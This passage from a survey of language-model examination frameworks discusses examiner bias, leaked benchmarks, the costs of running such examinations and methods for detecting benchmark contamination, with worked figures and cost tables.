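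An examiner can also favour itself through the questions it writes. When GPT-4o rewrote the DepthQA questions, its own score was 0.2 points lower than under ordinary LLM-as-a-judge marking. GPT-3.5 lost 7 points, Llama 3.1 70B about 3 and DeepSeek's small mathematics model about 10, while Qwen's mathematics model gained 6. GPT-4o may have been the strongest candidate, or questions with its own wording and choice of topic may have been easier for it to answer. These results come from only one examiner, so they can't separate the two explanations.

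A fair test of whether examiners favour themselves needs two models that each examine both themselves and the other. Suppose model X gives itself 90 and model Y 80, while Y gives X 75 and itself 73. X leads by 10 points with one examiner and by 2 with the other. Subtracting one lead from the other removes the difference in ability between the models, and also the difference in strictness between the examiners if each is equally strict with both models. The remaining 8 points are the combined advantage the models get from examining themselves. A third examiner, unrelated to either, would help show how much of that advantage each model gets.

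### An examiner that has memorized the test

If a benchmark has leaked to the candidate, it has probably leaked to the examiner too. Using another company's model as the examiner offers little protection, because developers collect training text from much the same public sources.

On one track of *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of research calculations in theoretical physics, recent models work without looking anything up. They still solved problems whose notation a person could not understand without the background paper, which suggests that they had memorized large parts of the research literature. An examiner of this generation has probably memorized any well-known benchmark too.

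A leak weakens *KIEval*'s filter in particular. An examiner that has memorized the answer key will reproduce the key's errors, so the filter no longer removes questions whose official answer is wrong.

If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, an examiner that has memorized the key will pass all 50. In each of these conversations, the interactor questions the candidate as if the wrong answer were correct. A candidate that has memorized the same error will agree with the interactor, while one that works out the right answer has to argue against it for five rounds.

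Taking seed questions from a benchmark published after the examiner's training ended can reduce this risk. A candidate trained later than the examiner may still have seen the benchmark, which is the situation the frameworks were designed for.

### When the candidate knows more than the examiner

*KIEval* assumes that an advanced model can reliably evaluate a less advanced one. This was reasonable in 2024, because GPT-4 was examining GPT-3.5 and open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation, particularly for hard benchmarks and for candidates more advanced than the examiner. They add that language models alone may not be good enough to evaluate mathematics, programming and fact-checking.

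At any time, the best model has no stronger model to examine it, so the assumption that the examiner is stronger than the candidate fails for at least that model. Laboratories face this problem when they test a new flagship model.

When the candidate is more accurate than the examiner, the examiner's objections mostly result from its own mistakes, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose the examiner's own answer is wrong 10% of the time, and its errors are independent of the candidate's. If the candidate is wrong 30% of the time, the examiner is right in about 79% of the cases where only one of them is right. If the candidate is wrong only 2% of the time, the candidate is right in about 84% of those cases.

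Answer keys written by human experts can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several problems, but the experts who had written the solutions were consulted and subtle errors were found in the solutions instead. Once the experts had corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. On the track that allowed it to look things up, Astra ended with one failure in the whole test.

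*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. One of its audits covered physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions written by experts. Of 98 rejected questions, the audit attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Leaving out the faulty questions raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47.28% to 78.66%. In a second benchmark on condensed matter theory, reviewers found errors in 30 of 50 questions. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the same model's score rose from 61.00% to 87.24%.

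These corrected scores may be slightly too high, because an audit of rejected answers finds the right ones among them but misses wrong answers that matched a wrong key. In the correction formula, this improves sensitivity but does not change specificity. If a benchmark with a faulty key leaks, a model that has memorized the key will also outscore one that does the physics correctly.

In both cases human experts settled who was right. A language model that examines a stronger one in conversation has no expert to consult, and it may treat a correct but unfamiliar argument as an error. The audit by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how often this could happen. Llama 3.1 8B examined many candidates stronger than itself, and its feedback was sound only 58.1% of the time. However, the audit does not separate the results by candidate, so this figure also includes feedback to weak models.

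A weaker model can sometimes be a useful examiner, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, an examiner that could never have thought of a pebble frozen into the ice can still check that the pebble displaces three millilitres of water while it floats with the ice and one millilitre once it sinks. This works when the candidate lays out its steps and each one is simple, but less well when the examiner has to know whether a cited fact is true.

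### GPT-4o marks a Polish legal examination

The difficulty with facts is clear in a study of the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates, and the researchers did not know the questions in advance.

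The examination has a multiple-choice test of 50 questions and a written part in which candidates draft a judgment on a set of facts. GPT-4.1 did best on the multiple-choice test with 74%, but none of the models passed the written part. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, and GPT-4o used eight criteria taken from the committee's documents. GPT-4o's marks often diverged from the committee's.

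The criteria give 30 of the 100 points for using existing, necessary and applicable law. Karp and colleagues built a search system to give the candidates laws and earlier judgments, but by their description the marker received only its instructions and the text of each answer. It therefore had to judge from memory whether a cited provision existed and applied. Inventing or misquoting provisions was one of the candidates' main faults, so the marker probably needed sources most when checking citations.

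Another 30 points are for structure, legal language, vocabulary, clarity and style. A model can earn most of them with a well-written judgment that reaches the wrong conclusion. Awarding points this way is the kind of error that makes specificity differ between candidates.

The study's title claims more than one examination can show. The study tested a single marker, older than at least one of the candidates, on a handful of long texts in a specialized field of Polish law. A newer model with access to the law might do considerably better. But Karp and colleagues argue that being right on average is not enough in law, and that applies to newer models too. A correction formula can fix the average mark of a hundred judgments without showing whether a particular candidate deserved to fail.

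### What can replace a guaranteed answer?

Yang objects that nothing guarantees the accuracy of answers in *KIEval*'s open dialogue, which makes the results less reliable. The objection is fair, but the faulty questions about regular expressions show that a written answer key guarantees little more. The frameworks have tried several ways to give the examiner a more reliable basis for its judgments, and each catches a different kind of error.

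*KIEval*'s filter on seed questions limits the test to what the examiner knows. If a candidate is stronger than the examiner, the filter removes the questions that would show its lead. Both models could then score close to 100 even though the candidate is better.

A reference answer helps the evaluator. Markers in the Thai bar examination study agreed much less without one. In the audit of Humanity's Last Exam, the grader rarely caused the errors, so marking against a key seems to work well. But the key itself may be wrong. An examiner that treats the reference solution as the only valid one, as GPT-4o sometimes did, will also penalize a candidate for using a different method.

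*DepthCharge* and *StructEval* use retrieval to give the examiner a text to rely on instead of its memory, which would have helped the marker of the Polish judgments. But the examiner can still misuse the text. *AdEval*'s background passage explains that the plus sign stands for a choice, yet the questions written from it still use the sign in other senses.

Several evaluators can outvote one that makes a mistake. If each of three is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

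3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10% of cases. If all three learned the same false explanation of floating ice from the web, they make the same error and the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. A vote can also defeat the one evaluator that is right, which is most likely when a strong candidate gives an answer that only the best evaluator can follow.

If a program can check the answer, it is usually a better choice than a language model. It can run the code, try a regular expression on test strings or calculate the volume of the displaced brine. Yu and colleagues suggest combining language models with methods specific to the task. Such programs can check only part of a conversation, since they can't decide whether an explanation of buoyancy is sound.

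The physicists' procedure is a good model for the rest. Human experts can look first at the replies the examiner rejected, especially when the candidate is strong and gives clear reasoning for its answer. They should also read a random sample of the accepted replies, because an error that the examiner and the candidate share will never show up as a disagreement.

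## What does an examination cost in computation and effort?

Yu and colleagues estimated that examining one candidate with *KIEval* cost about $27 in OpenAI fees for using GPT-4 as interactor and evaluator. This estimate excludes the candidate's own computation, which they report separately, and all the human work of building and checking the examination.

### The bill for one candidate

Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The text a model reads (input) has one price and the text it writes (output) has a higher one. Yu and colleagues counted the tokens for 200 seed questions with up to five rounds each, averaged over their five benchmarks:

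| Role | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interactor | 557,000 | 28,000 | 6.41 |
| Evaluator | 1,546,000 | 203,000 | 21.55 |
| Both | 2,103,000 | 231,000 | 27.96 |

The last column assumes 10 dollars per million input tokens and 30 dollars per million output tokens. Yu and colleagues mention only OpenAI's GPT-4 pricing, but these prices exactly reproduce their estimate of 2,796 dollars for 100 candidates.

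Marking accounts for 77% of the cost. The interactor's questions are about 30 tokens each. In each round, the evaluator writes more than 200 tokens of comments and marks, and must also read the conversation and its own earlier marks.

The cost also depends on the benchmark. By the same calculation, an examination cost about 25 dollars on C-Eval and about 31 on MMLU. Many C-Eval conversations ended early, so a weak candidate is somewhat cheaper to examine than a strong one. Examining all seven candidates on all five benchmarks would have cost roughly 980 dollars.

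Running the candidate also takes computation. On Nvidia A100 graphics chips, one benchmark took 0.74 GPU hours for the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, 0.99 for the 13-billion model and 9.38 for the 70-billion model. (A GPU hour is one chip running for an hour.) The jump for the largest model probably comes from having to spread it over several chips. If an A100 rents for two dollars an hour, running the candidate costs about 1.50 dollars for the smallest model and 19 dollars for the largest.

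There is no matching figure for GPT-3.5, which ran on OpenAI's machines. For a candidate like that, the replies are the main expense. *KIEval* limits each reply to 200 words, or about 270 tokens, so a thousand replies total at most about 270,000 tokens. At 40 dollars per million output tokens, a typical price for a leading model in late 2026, they would cost up to almost 11 dollars, plus a few dollars for reading the questions.

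### Why longer conversations cost disproportionately more

In *KIEval*'s algorithm, the program sends the examiner the whole conversation again in every round. Suppose the instructions take F tokens and each round adds h tokens of new text. The evaluator then reads F + h tokens in the first round, F + 2h in the second, and so on. Over n rounds, this adds up to

input = nF + h × n(n + 1)/2

The evaluator's printed instructions are about 700 tokens long. The evaluator used 1,546,000 input tokens in total, or 7,730 per conversation, so h would be about 280 if every conversation had lasted five rounds. With these values, one conversation takes 7,700 input tokens for five rounds, 22,400 for ten and 72,800 for twenty.

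Doubling the rounds from five to ten therefore multiplies the input by 2.9. This factor approaches four in longer conversations, where the n² term outweighs the instructions. Output grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

Most of this input is repeated. Of the 7,700 tokens in a five-round conversation, 2,100 are new (the instructions, counted once, and five additions of 280 tokens each). The model has already processed the other 5,600, or 73%, at least once. A similar estimate for the interactor gives the same share.

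### The same examination at late-2026 prices

Companies now offer prompt caching, in which they store processed text and charge much less for it when the next request begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but reading a million tokens from the cache costs 20 cents. Storing new text in the cache for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input.

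Reasoning models also raise the cost, because providers charge for their hidden chain of thought as output. The length of that chain depends partly on the reasoning effort setting, for which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max.

The table shows what *KIEval*'s original token counts would cost with two cheap models and two leading ones, at the standard rates in Anthropic's list and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The third column assumes that three quarters of the input comes from the cache. The last column adds 1,000 hidden tokens for each of 2,000 calls (one question and one set of marks in each of 1,000 rounds). The figure of 1,000 hidden tokens per call is a guess, and the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

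| Examiner | Same tokens, no caching | With caching | With caching and hidden reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.33 dollars | 0.20 dollars | 1.20 dollars |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.33 dollars | 0.20 dollars | 1.20 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.06 dollars | 14.81 dollars | 94.81 dollars |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.58 dollars | 19.70 dollars | 119.70 dollars |

For the same number of tokens, a leading model costs about as much as GPT-4 Turbo did when *KIEval* came out, and a cheap one costs about an eightieth of that. Prices for leading models are still falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the previous version's prices as 10 and 50 dollars, a quarter more than the new version's.

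Hidden reasoning affects the bill far more than caching does. With Fable 5.2, it adds 80 dollars, while caching saves 11. A good first step in cutting the bill is therefore to check whether the marks get worse at a lower level of effort.

Caching removes most of the extra cost of long conversations. Without it, the evaluator's input with Fable 5.2 costs about 6 cents for a five-round conversation and 58 cents for a twenty-round one. With caching, the twenty-round conversation costs less than 8 cents.

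These sums are approximate. Token counts from 2024 don't carry over exactly, because models divide text into tokens differently. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's price page, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors use a new tokenizer. Providers may also refuse to cache very short prompts, and some of *KIEval*'s are short.

Anthropic also charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate answer. An examination can use this discount by sending each round of all 200 conversations together. However, the answers may take more than five minutes, by which time the cheapest cache will have expired, and writing to the one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price.

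### One candidate or a hundred

*KIEval* marks each candidate separately, so the examiner's bill rises in proportion to the number of candidates. Other methods show a judge two candidates' answers and ask which is better. With N candidates, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Yu and colleagues estimated 16 dollars for each pair:

| Candidates | *KIEval* | Pairs to compare | Pairwise comparison |
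| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 279 dollars | 45 | 720 dollars |
| 100 | 2,796 dollars | 4,950 | 79,200 dollars |

The published table also lists 16 dollars for pairwise comparison of a single model, but that must be the price for one pair, since a pairwise comparison needs two models.

Comparing candidates in pairs is cheaper than examining each one with *KIEval* for up to four candidates, and more expensive from five onwards. The difference is largest for someone maintaining a leaderboard. After the first 100 candidates, adding one more costs 28 dollars with *KIEval* and 1,600 dollars when comparing it with all the others.

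This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of the pairwise method, which doesn't require comparing every pair. Comparing all 100 candidates with one fixed reference model would cost 1,600 dollars, less than *KIEval*, but would provide little information about candidates that are much better or worse than the reference.

### What does a "round" cost in other frameworks?

Kim and colleagues compare costs in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, converting every automatic method to GPT-4 Turbo prices. Their comparison includes MINT, an earlier benchmark in which models solve problems over several turns and receive feedback. The middle column gives their figures, and the last column shows those figures multiplied by 200.

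| Method | Published cost "per evaluation round" | Cost of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-as-a-judge, one judgement | 0.0103 dollars | 2.06 dollars |
| MINT | 0.0563 dollars | 11.26 dollars |
| *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* | 0.0720 dollars | 14.40 dollars |
| *KIEval* | 0.135 dollars | 27.00 dollars |
| Human | 2.437 dollars | 487.40 dollars |

The unit given for the *KIEval* figure is misleading. The figure is 27 dollars divided by 200 conversations, so it is the price of one conversation of up to five rounds, or 13.5 cents. If all five rounds take place, each costs a fifth of that, or 2.7 cents.

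The 7.2 cents for *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* probably covers a whole interview, not a single round. An interview with three attempts takes about seven calls to the examiner: three to mark the attempts, two to write hints, one to ask a follow-up and one to mark the reply. The published cost is almost exactly seven times that of a single judgement. On that reading, the table compares one whole conversation with another, and *KIEval* costs nearly twice as much. If the 7.2 cents covered only one round, each round would cost more than twice as much as one of *KIEval*'s, even though the table makes *KIEval* look more expensive.

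The two conversations still involve different tasks. Much of the computation in *KIEval* goes into producing five sets of marks with a comment on every dimension. An interview can also end sooner, because a candidate that solves the problem at the first attempt needs no hints.

The human figure comes from the MINT paper, where people gave feedback on different tasks, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of a human examiner here. By that figure, a human costs 18 times as much as a *KIEval* conversation and 34 times as much as an interview by GPT-4 Turbo. At late-2026 prices, a *KIEval* conversation using Fable 5.2, a leading model that reasons before it marks, costs 47 cents including caching and hidden reasoning, so a human costs only about five times as much.

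Kim and colleagues also say that their evaluation takes minutes, whereas Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer, needs days to collect enough votes. The rounds of an interview must run in sequence, but a program can run hundreds of interviews at the same time.

### How many questions are enough?

A larger sample gives a more precise score, but precision is expensive. For a score of 50% on N questions marked right or wrong, the earlier formula for chance variation gives a standard error of √(0.25/N). With 200 questions this is about 3.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many questions:

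| Seed questions | Standard error at 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14 dollars | 0.60 dollars | 47 dollars |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 28 dollars | 1.20 dollars | 95 dollars |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 112 dollars | 4.80 dollars | 379 dollars |

The costs for the two newer models include caching and hidden reasoning. Halving the error again would take 3,200 questions, but the ARC-Challenge test set has only about 1,170. For a small benchmark, the number of seed questions can limit precision before the budget does.

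*KIEval*'s scores should be a little more precise than the table indicates, because its marks run from 1 to 4 and can fall between right and wrong. When Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters, GPT-4's overall marks had a variance of 1.512, which is a standard deviation of 1.23 steps, or 41 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With 200 conversations, the standard error would be 2.9 points. Those marks came from seven candidates of very different quality, so the error for a single candidate is probably smaller.

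Adding questions improves the precision of a score more than adding rounds. Suppose that marks in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five rounds then reduces the variance to 60% of that of a single mark, while averaging five marks from separate conversations reduces it to 20%. Separate one-round conversations would also use fewer tokens, since there is no history to send again. But the later rounds are meant to catch a candidate that recites a good first explanation, as in the brine example, and one-round conversations would miss it. An examination therefore needs a few rounds per question for depth and more seed questions for precision.

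Repeating the whole examination on the same questions has a similar limit. Five runs take as much computation as one run on 1,000 questions. They show how much the scores vary, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions. In *AdEval*, Yang tested each group of data five times at a temperature of zero. That setting removes some of the random variation, but the 300 sampled questions stay the same.

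In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim and colleagues tried to show that a small sample of questions is enough. They drew random samples of 100, 300 and 500 from their 500 results, 10,000 times for each size, and tested whether the samples differed from the full set. They found no significant difference at any size (p = 0.809, 0.832 and 0.766).

This doesn't show that 100 questions are enough. Random samples of any size have, on average, the same score as the full set, so a test for a difference will usually find none. The p-value was even higher for 100 questions than for 500, although the smaller sample is less precise. For GPT-4o's first-attempt score of 44.4% in mathematics, the standard error is about 5.0 points with 100 questions and 2.2 with 500. Whether 5 points is acceptable depends on how far apart the candidates' scores are.

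### The work behind the examination

The published bills cover only part of what somebody would have to pay for or do:

| Item | What the papers report |
| --- | --- |
| Examiner's tokens | Counts for each role and benchmark in *KIEval*; a price per evaluation in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* |
| Candidate's computation | GPU hours for three LLaMA-2 models in *KIEval* |
| Writing and testing instructions | The instructions themselves, but no working hours |
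| Reading the marks out of the replies | A required output format, but no failure rate or working hours |
| Web search | A remark in *AdEval* that it takes "much time" |
| Difficulty tuning | Accuracy after each pass in *AdEval*, but no cost |
| Human audit | Number of items and reviewers, but no working hours |

The instructions for *KIEval* are the easiest to reuse. Each of the three roles has one set, and none of the sets mentions a subject, so *KIEval* used the same text for school science and Chinese exams. However, this also means the evaluator has no guidance on what a good answer in chemistry or law looks like.

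*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* needs more work for each subject. Kim and colleagues print 11 sets of instructions (five for mathematics, four for DepthQA and two for writing the report) and keep others in their code repository. They advise rewriting the marking criteria and the strategy for follow-up questions when adapting the framework. In programming, for example, the examiner could mark correctness, efficiency and style, then ask about unusual inputs.

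Kim and colleagues also provide a software package, which they used without the rewriting step to examine six models on 316 reasoning questions from MINT. A package like this saves most of the programming, but somebody who knows the subject still has to write and test the instructions. Each test run also uses tokens, which the published costs don't include.

The program must also extract the marks from the examiner's reply. Both frameworks ask for JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. If the examiner leaves out a bracket or a field, the program has to detect the fault and ask again, or the mark is lost. This was probably a bigger problem with the models of 2023 than it is now, but a long examination still needs a rule for handling faulty replies.

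#### Search, graphs and tuning

A prepared test moves the work to before the examination. For each seed question, *AdEval* makes one call to extract the knowledge points and another for the main idea. It then runs one search and makes one call to write a question for each selected knowledge point. With 300 seeds and two points each, producing 600 new questions takes 1,800 calls, including the 600 searches. Having three models vote on every question takes another 1,800.

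Yang limited the number of knowledge points because the searches were slow. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10 dollars per 1,000 searches, so 600 searches would cost 6 dollars. Reading the results can cost more, depending on the model. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. If each search returns four such pages, 600 searches would return 6 million tokens, which would cost 48 dollars to read with Fable 5.2 and 60 cents with Haiku 5.5.

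Difficulty tuning adds further passes, and the reference model has to answer all the new questions in each one. In the earlier example, where it gets 72% right instead of 60%, a single pass over 600 questions can mean rewriting all 432 that it got right. The number of passes isn't known in advance, so the computation and effort needed for tuning are harder to predict than those for any other part of the examination.

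For *JudgeAgent*, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to list the entities for the graph from the benchmark's reference texts. At current prices, reading 10 million tokens of these texts would cost $1 with a cheap model and $80 with Fable 5.2, plus the cost of writing out the lists. Finding the texts may be the bigger difficulty, since many benchmarks include only questions and answers.

Examiners can reuse the graph or the prepared test with any number of candidates until it leaks, but they have to start each conversation with a new candidate from scratch.

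#### Human audits

Kim and colleagues audited the examiner in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*. Four of them reviewed 1,019 pieces of work, 412 by GPT-4o and about 300 by each of the two Llama models. Two more people labelled 100 cases to test whether the reviewers agreed, and the kappa was 0.653.

If each check cost 2.437 dollars, the cost table's figure for a human, the 412 checks of GPT-4o alone would cost about 1,000 dollars, as much as 36 *KIEval* examinations. The real cost could be quite different, because following a mathematical proof takes longer than noticing a repeated hint.

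Yu and colleagues built a small website to collect their 300 human ratings. The raters were co-authors who volunteered, so the paper lists no wages. A company that wanted the same check for legal or medical questions would have to hire experts, who could easily cost more than the rest of the examination.

### When a company withdraws the examiner

An audit applies only to the model that the reviewers checked, and companies regularly withdraw old models. *KIEval*'s examiner was a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which no longer appears on OpenAI's list of flagship models. The second evaluator, Claude 3 Opus, came out in early 2024, and by October 2025 Anthropic's price list marked it as deprecated, the usual step before withdrawal.

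A laboratory that loses access to its examiner can no longer add candidates to its old results. It can re-examine every earlier candidate with a new examiner, or have a new evaluator mark the saved conversations. For 100 candidates, with caching and hidden reasoning as before, new examinations would cost about $9,500 with Fable 5.2 and $120 with Haiku 5.5. Marking the saved conversations would cost about $5,200 and $66, respectively.

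Candidate models are retired too, and marking their saved replies again may then be the only option, because nobody can put new questions to a model that no longer runs. By June 2026, Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the models Yang tested with *AdEval*, except on two partner companies' platforms.

An open model avoids the problem because the laboratory can keep its own copy for as long as it has suitable hardware. This is a second reason, besides repeatability, to run the examiner locally. The LLaMA-2 model with 70 billion parameters needed 9.38 GPU hours per benchmark as a candidate. As an examiner it would have to process much more text, so the computation might cost some tens of dollars per candidate. That is more than a cheap commercial model costs, but the laboratory would not risk having to repeat the human audit at a time someone else determines.

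## When would a cheaper check do?

Examining one candidate with a leading model from late 2026 costs roughly 100 dollars, and people must also check the examiner. Researchers can run cheaper checks without a conversation by measuring how predictable a benchmark's text is to the candidate, altering the benchmark's questions, or writing new ones.

### Can a model's own probabilities reveal a leak?

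A model should rarely assign very low probabilities to tokens in a text it was trained on. Min-K% Prob, a detection method from 2023, averages the log probabilities of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. It ignores the other tokens because words like "the" are easy to predict in any text. A higher average suggests that the text was in the model's training data.

Suppose a question has 20 tokens and K is 10, so only two tokens count. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the score is (−6.9 − 4.6)/2, or about −5.8. A model that has stored the question might give them 0.2 and 0.5, for a score of about −1.2.

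Researchers usually report the success of such methods as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

For *KIEval*, Yu and colleagues tried Min-K% Prob on the models to which they had leaked the ARC-Challenge test set. They used 200 leaked questions and 200 unleaked ones from the benchmark's training set. The AUC was 0.89 for the leak in pre-training but only 0.54 for the leak in fine-tuning, about the same as for the clean model (0.53). The method therefore missed a leak that had raised accuracy by 17 points.

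Yu and colleagues suspect that this is because fine-tuning trains a model to produce only the answer. In the ice example, it would make the letter B more probable but barely change the probabilities of the words in the question. An experiment by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, supports this. They trained a small model further on text that included items from SQuAD, a reading test. Exact copies left the clearest trace, and paraphrases left a weaker one. Training on answers alone left no trace they could distinguish from the normal drift of further training. Measuring the probability of the answer instead wouldn't help much, because a model that can solve the problem also gives B a high probability.

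However, detection doesn't always work for pre-training and fail for fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. It matched texts from inside and outside the training data closely in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. The best methods reached an average AUC of only 0.68, and Min-K% Prob reached 0.66. The type of text mattered more than the stage of training. Among the methods that worked reasonably well, the average AUC was 0.50 for academic papers from pre-training but 0.90 for worked GSM8K solutions from the last stage. On the newer OLMo 3, the five best methods scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on GSM8K problems, so detection can work very well for some popular benchmarks.

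These methods need the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide in full. Two methods in *OLMo-Detect* that rely only on questioning the model did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.49 each. Another method, Self-Critique, from *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), is meant to detect leaks from the stage where a model practises tasks for a reward. It reached an AUC of only 0.47.

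The choice of comparison texts can also distort the result. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues stopped matching the two groups of texts, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, some up and some down. Comparing an old benchmark with new questions in a different style may therefore detect the difference in style instead of the leak.

### What does "no evidence of a leak" mean?

A method that is weak on single questions can still detect a leak across a whole benchmark, because small differences add up. Shihab and colleagues give a rough formula for the smallest leaked share that a test can detect in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

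smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC can be converted to e. With 1,000 questions and a large set of clean questions for comparison, the formula gives:

| AUC | e | Smallest detectable share |
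| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.89 | 1.73 | 5% |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 12% |
| 0.54 | 0.14 | 55% |

With an AUC of 0.54, the test would probably miss a leak of a third of the benchmark. A negative result therefore means little unless the testers also report what they could have detected. The formula is only a rough guide. In direct trials with the small numbers of questions it recommended, it missed its target in all nine cases, and Shihab and colleagues now recommend simulating the test instead. They also cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and others, in which only 201 of 335 leak tests were correct.

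Even a perfect detector would leave open whether the candidate could have answered the questions anyway.

### Why do two counts of leaked MMLU questions differ so much?

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* used two methods to check the same 513 MMLU questions for leaks. A web search for matching text flagged 13.8% as leaked. A memory probe flagged an average of 72.5% across six models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B.

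One reason for the gap is that the search covers web pages, while the probe tests what the model itself can fill in. The search can miss paraphrases and pages that the search engine doesn't return, and a page it finds may never have entered any training data.

The flagging rules matter at least as much. The search flagged a question only if it found more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences and also the correct answer. The probe flagged a question if the model succeeded at either of two tasks. In the first, the researchers hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the hidden one, counting it as a success if half of the words matched. In the second, they removed the longest content word from the question, and the model had to supply it exactly.

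A model can pass both tasks without having seen the question. If the hidden option in the ice question is "The level falls", a model might guess "The level rises", which matches two words out of three. In the other task, the missing word might be "happens" in "What happens as the ice melts?", which almost anyone could fill in. The study compares the results with random guessing, but a fair comparison would be with a capable model that had never seen MMLU. Reproducing a hidden option word for word is better evidence of memory, and the models did that in only 14.2% of cases. The true share of leaked questions could be well above 13.8%, but the probe doesn't show that it is 72.5%.

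The study also tested altered wording by having GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions to describe important things instead of naming them. For example, "fresh water" might become "what comes out of a kitchen tap". Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%, though a second table, by subject, gives a drop of 11.5 points for what should be the same comparison. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, gained 0.6.

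These drops could come from recall, but indirect wording also makes a question harder, and the study had no clean model with which to measure that effect. DeepSeek-R1's results also look faulty. It got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, and never supplied a missing word exactly, although the other five models did so at least half the time. A program that misread the model's replies seems a more likely cause than the special kind of memorization the study proposes.

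### Questions that should change the answer

An altered question is more informative if recall and understanding lead to different answers, as they do for the ice cube in brine. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this on benchmarks that supply a long text with each question. They kept the text the same but had GPT-4o change the question so that the old answer should no longer be correct. The models could also reply that they didn't know. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%.

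This is more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the model makes exactly the mistake expected from recall. But the old answer is still in the text, so a careless reader could pick it too. On a second benchmark, GPT-4o picked the old answer only 2% of the time.

Rewording that kept the meaning gave much less consistent results. On another benchmark, Qwen3-8B lost 33 points but Phi-4 gained 17. It's hard to see how a leak could cause that gain, so rewording must have effects of its own, and a drop of similar size doesn't prove a leak.

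Fang and colleagues also rewrote the supplied texts so that the correct answers changed. GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 45%. They chose the versions that contradicted the model's knowledge most strongly, so some of the drop may come from models reasonably answering from that knowledge instead of from a false text. The method also needs a text to rewrite, which rules out most questions in MMLU or GSM8K.

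### Do models do better on questions they have memorized?

All these checks assume that memorized questions raise the score. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*. They counted an MMLU question as memorized if a model could write out all of its options after seeing only the question and five examples from the same subject. By this measure, three models with 7 billion parameters had memorized 6.5% to 7.0% of the questions. Accuracy on those questions was 47.2% lower than on the rest. They conclude that learning by rote and learning the subject are separate processes.

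A much simpler explanation may be that the models copied the answer options from the examples in their prompts. Of the 14,042 questions in the MMLU test, 895 are in the moral scenarios subject, where every question has the same four options. Xu and colleagues noticed this problem and say they removed questions with repeated options. But 14,006 questions remained, so at least 859 of the 895 must have been among them. The models "memorized" between 909 and 982 questions. Most of these were probably moral scenarios, on which small models of that time did little better than guessing.

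A second result has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues scored each question for memorization and for ability, and reported correlations of around −0.8 between the two scores. They used only questions from two opposite corners of a chart of these scores, where one score was high and the other low. Even if questions were spread evenly over the chart, those corners alone would give a correlation of about −0.87. The corners held somewhat more questions than chance predicts (35% to 45% instead of 32%), so there may be a weak relationship. This result isn't a good reason to assume that leaks are harmless, since planted leaks usually raise scores by tens of points.

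### Twenty ways to rewrite a test

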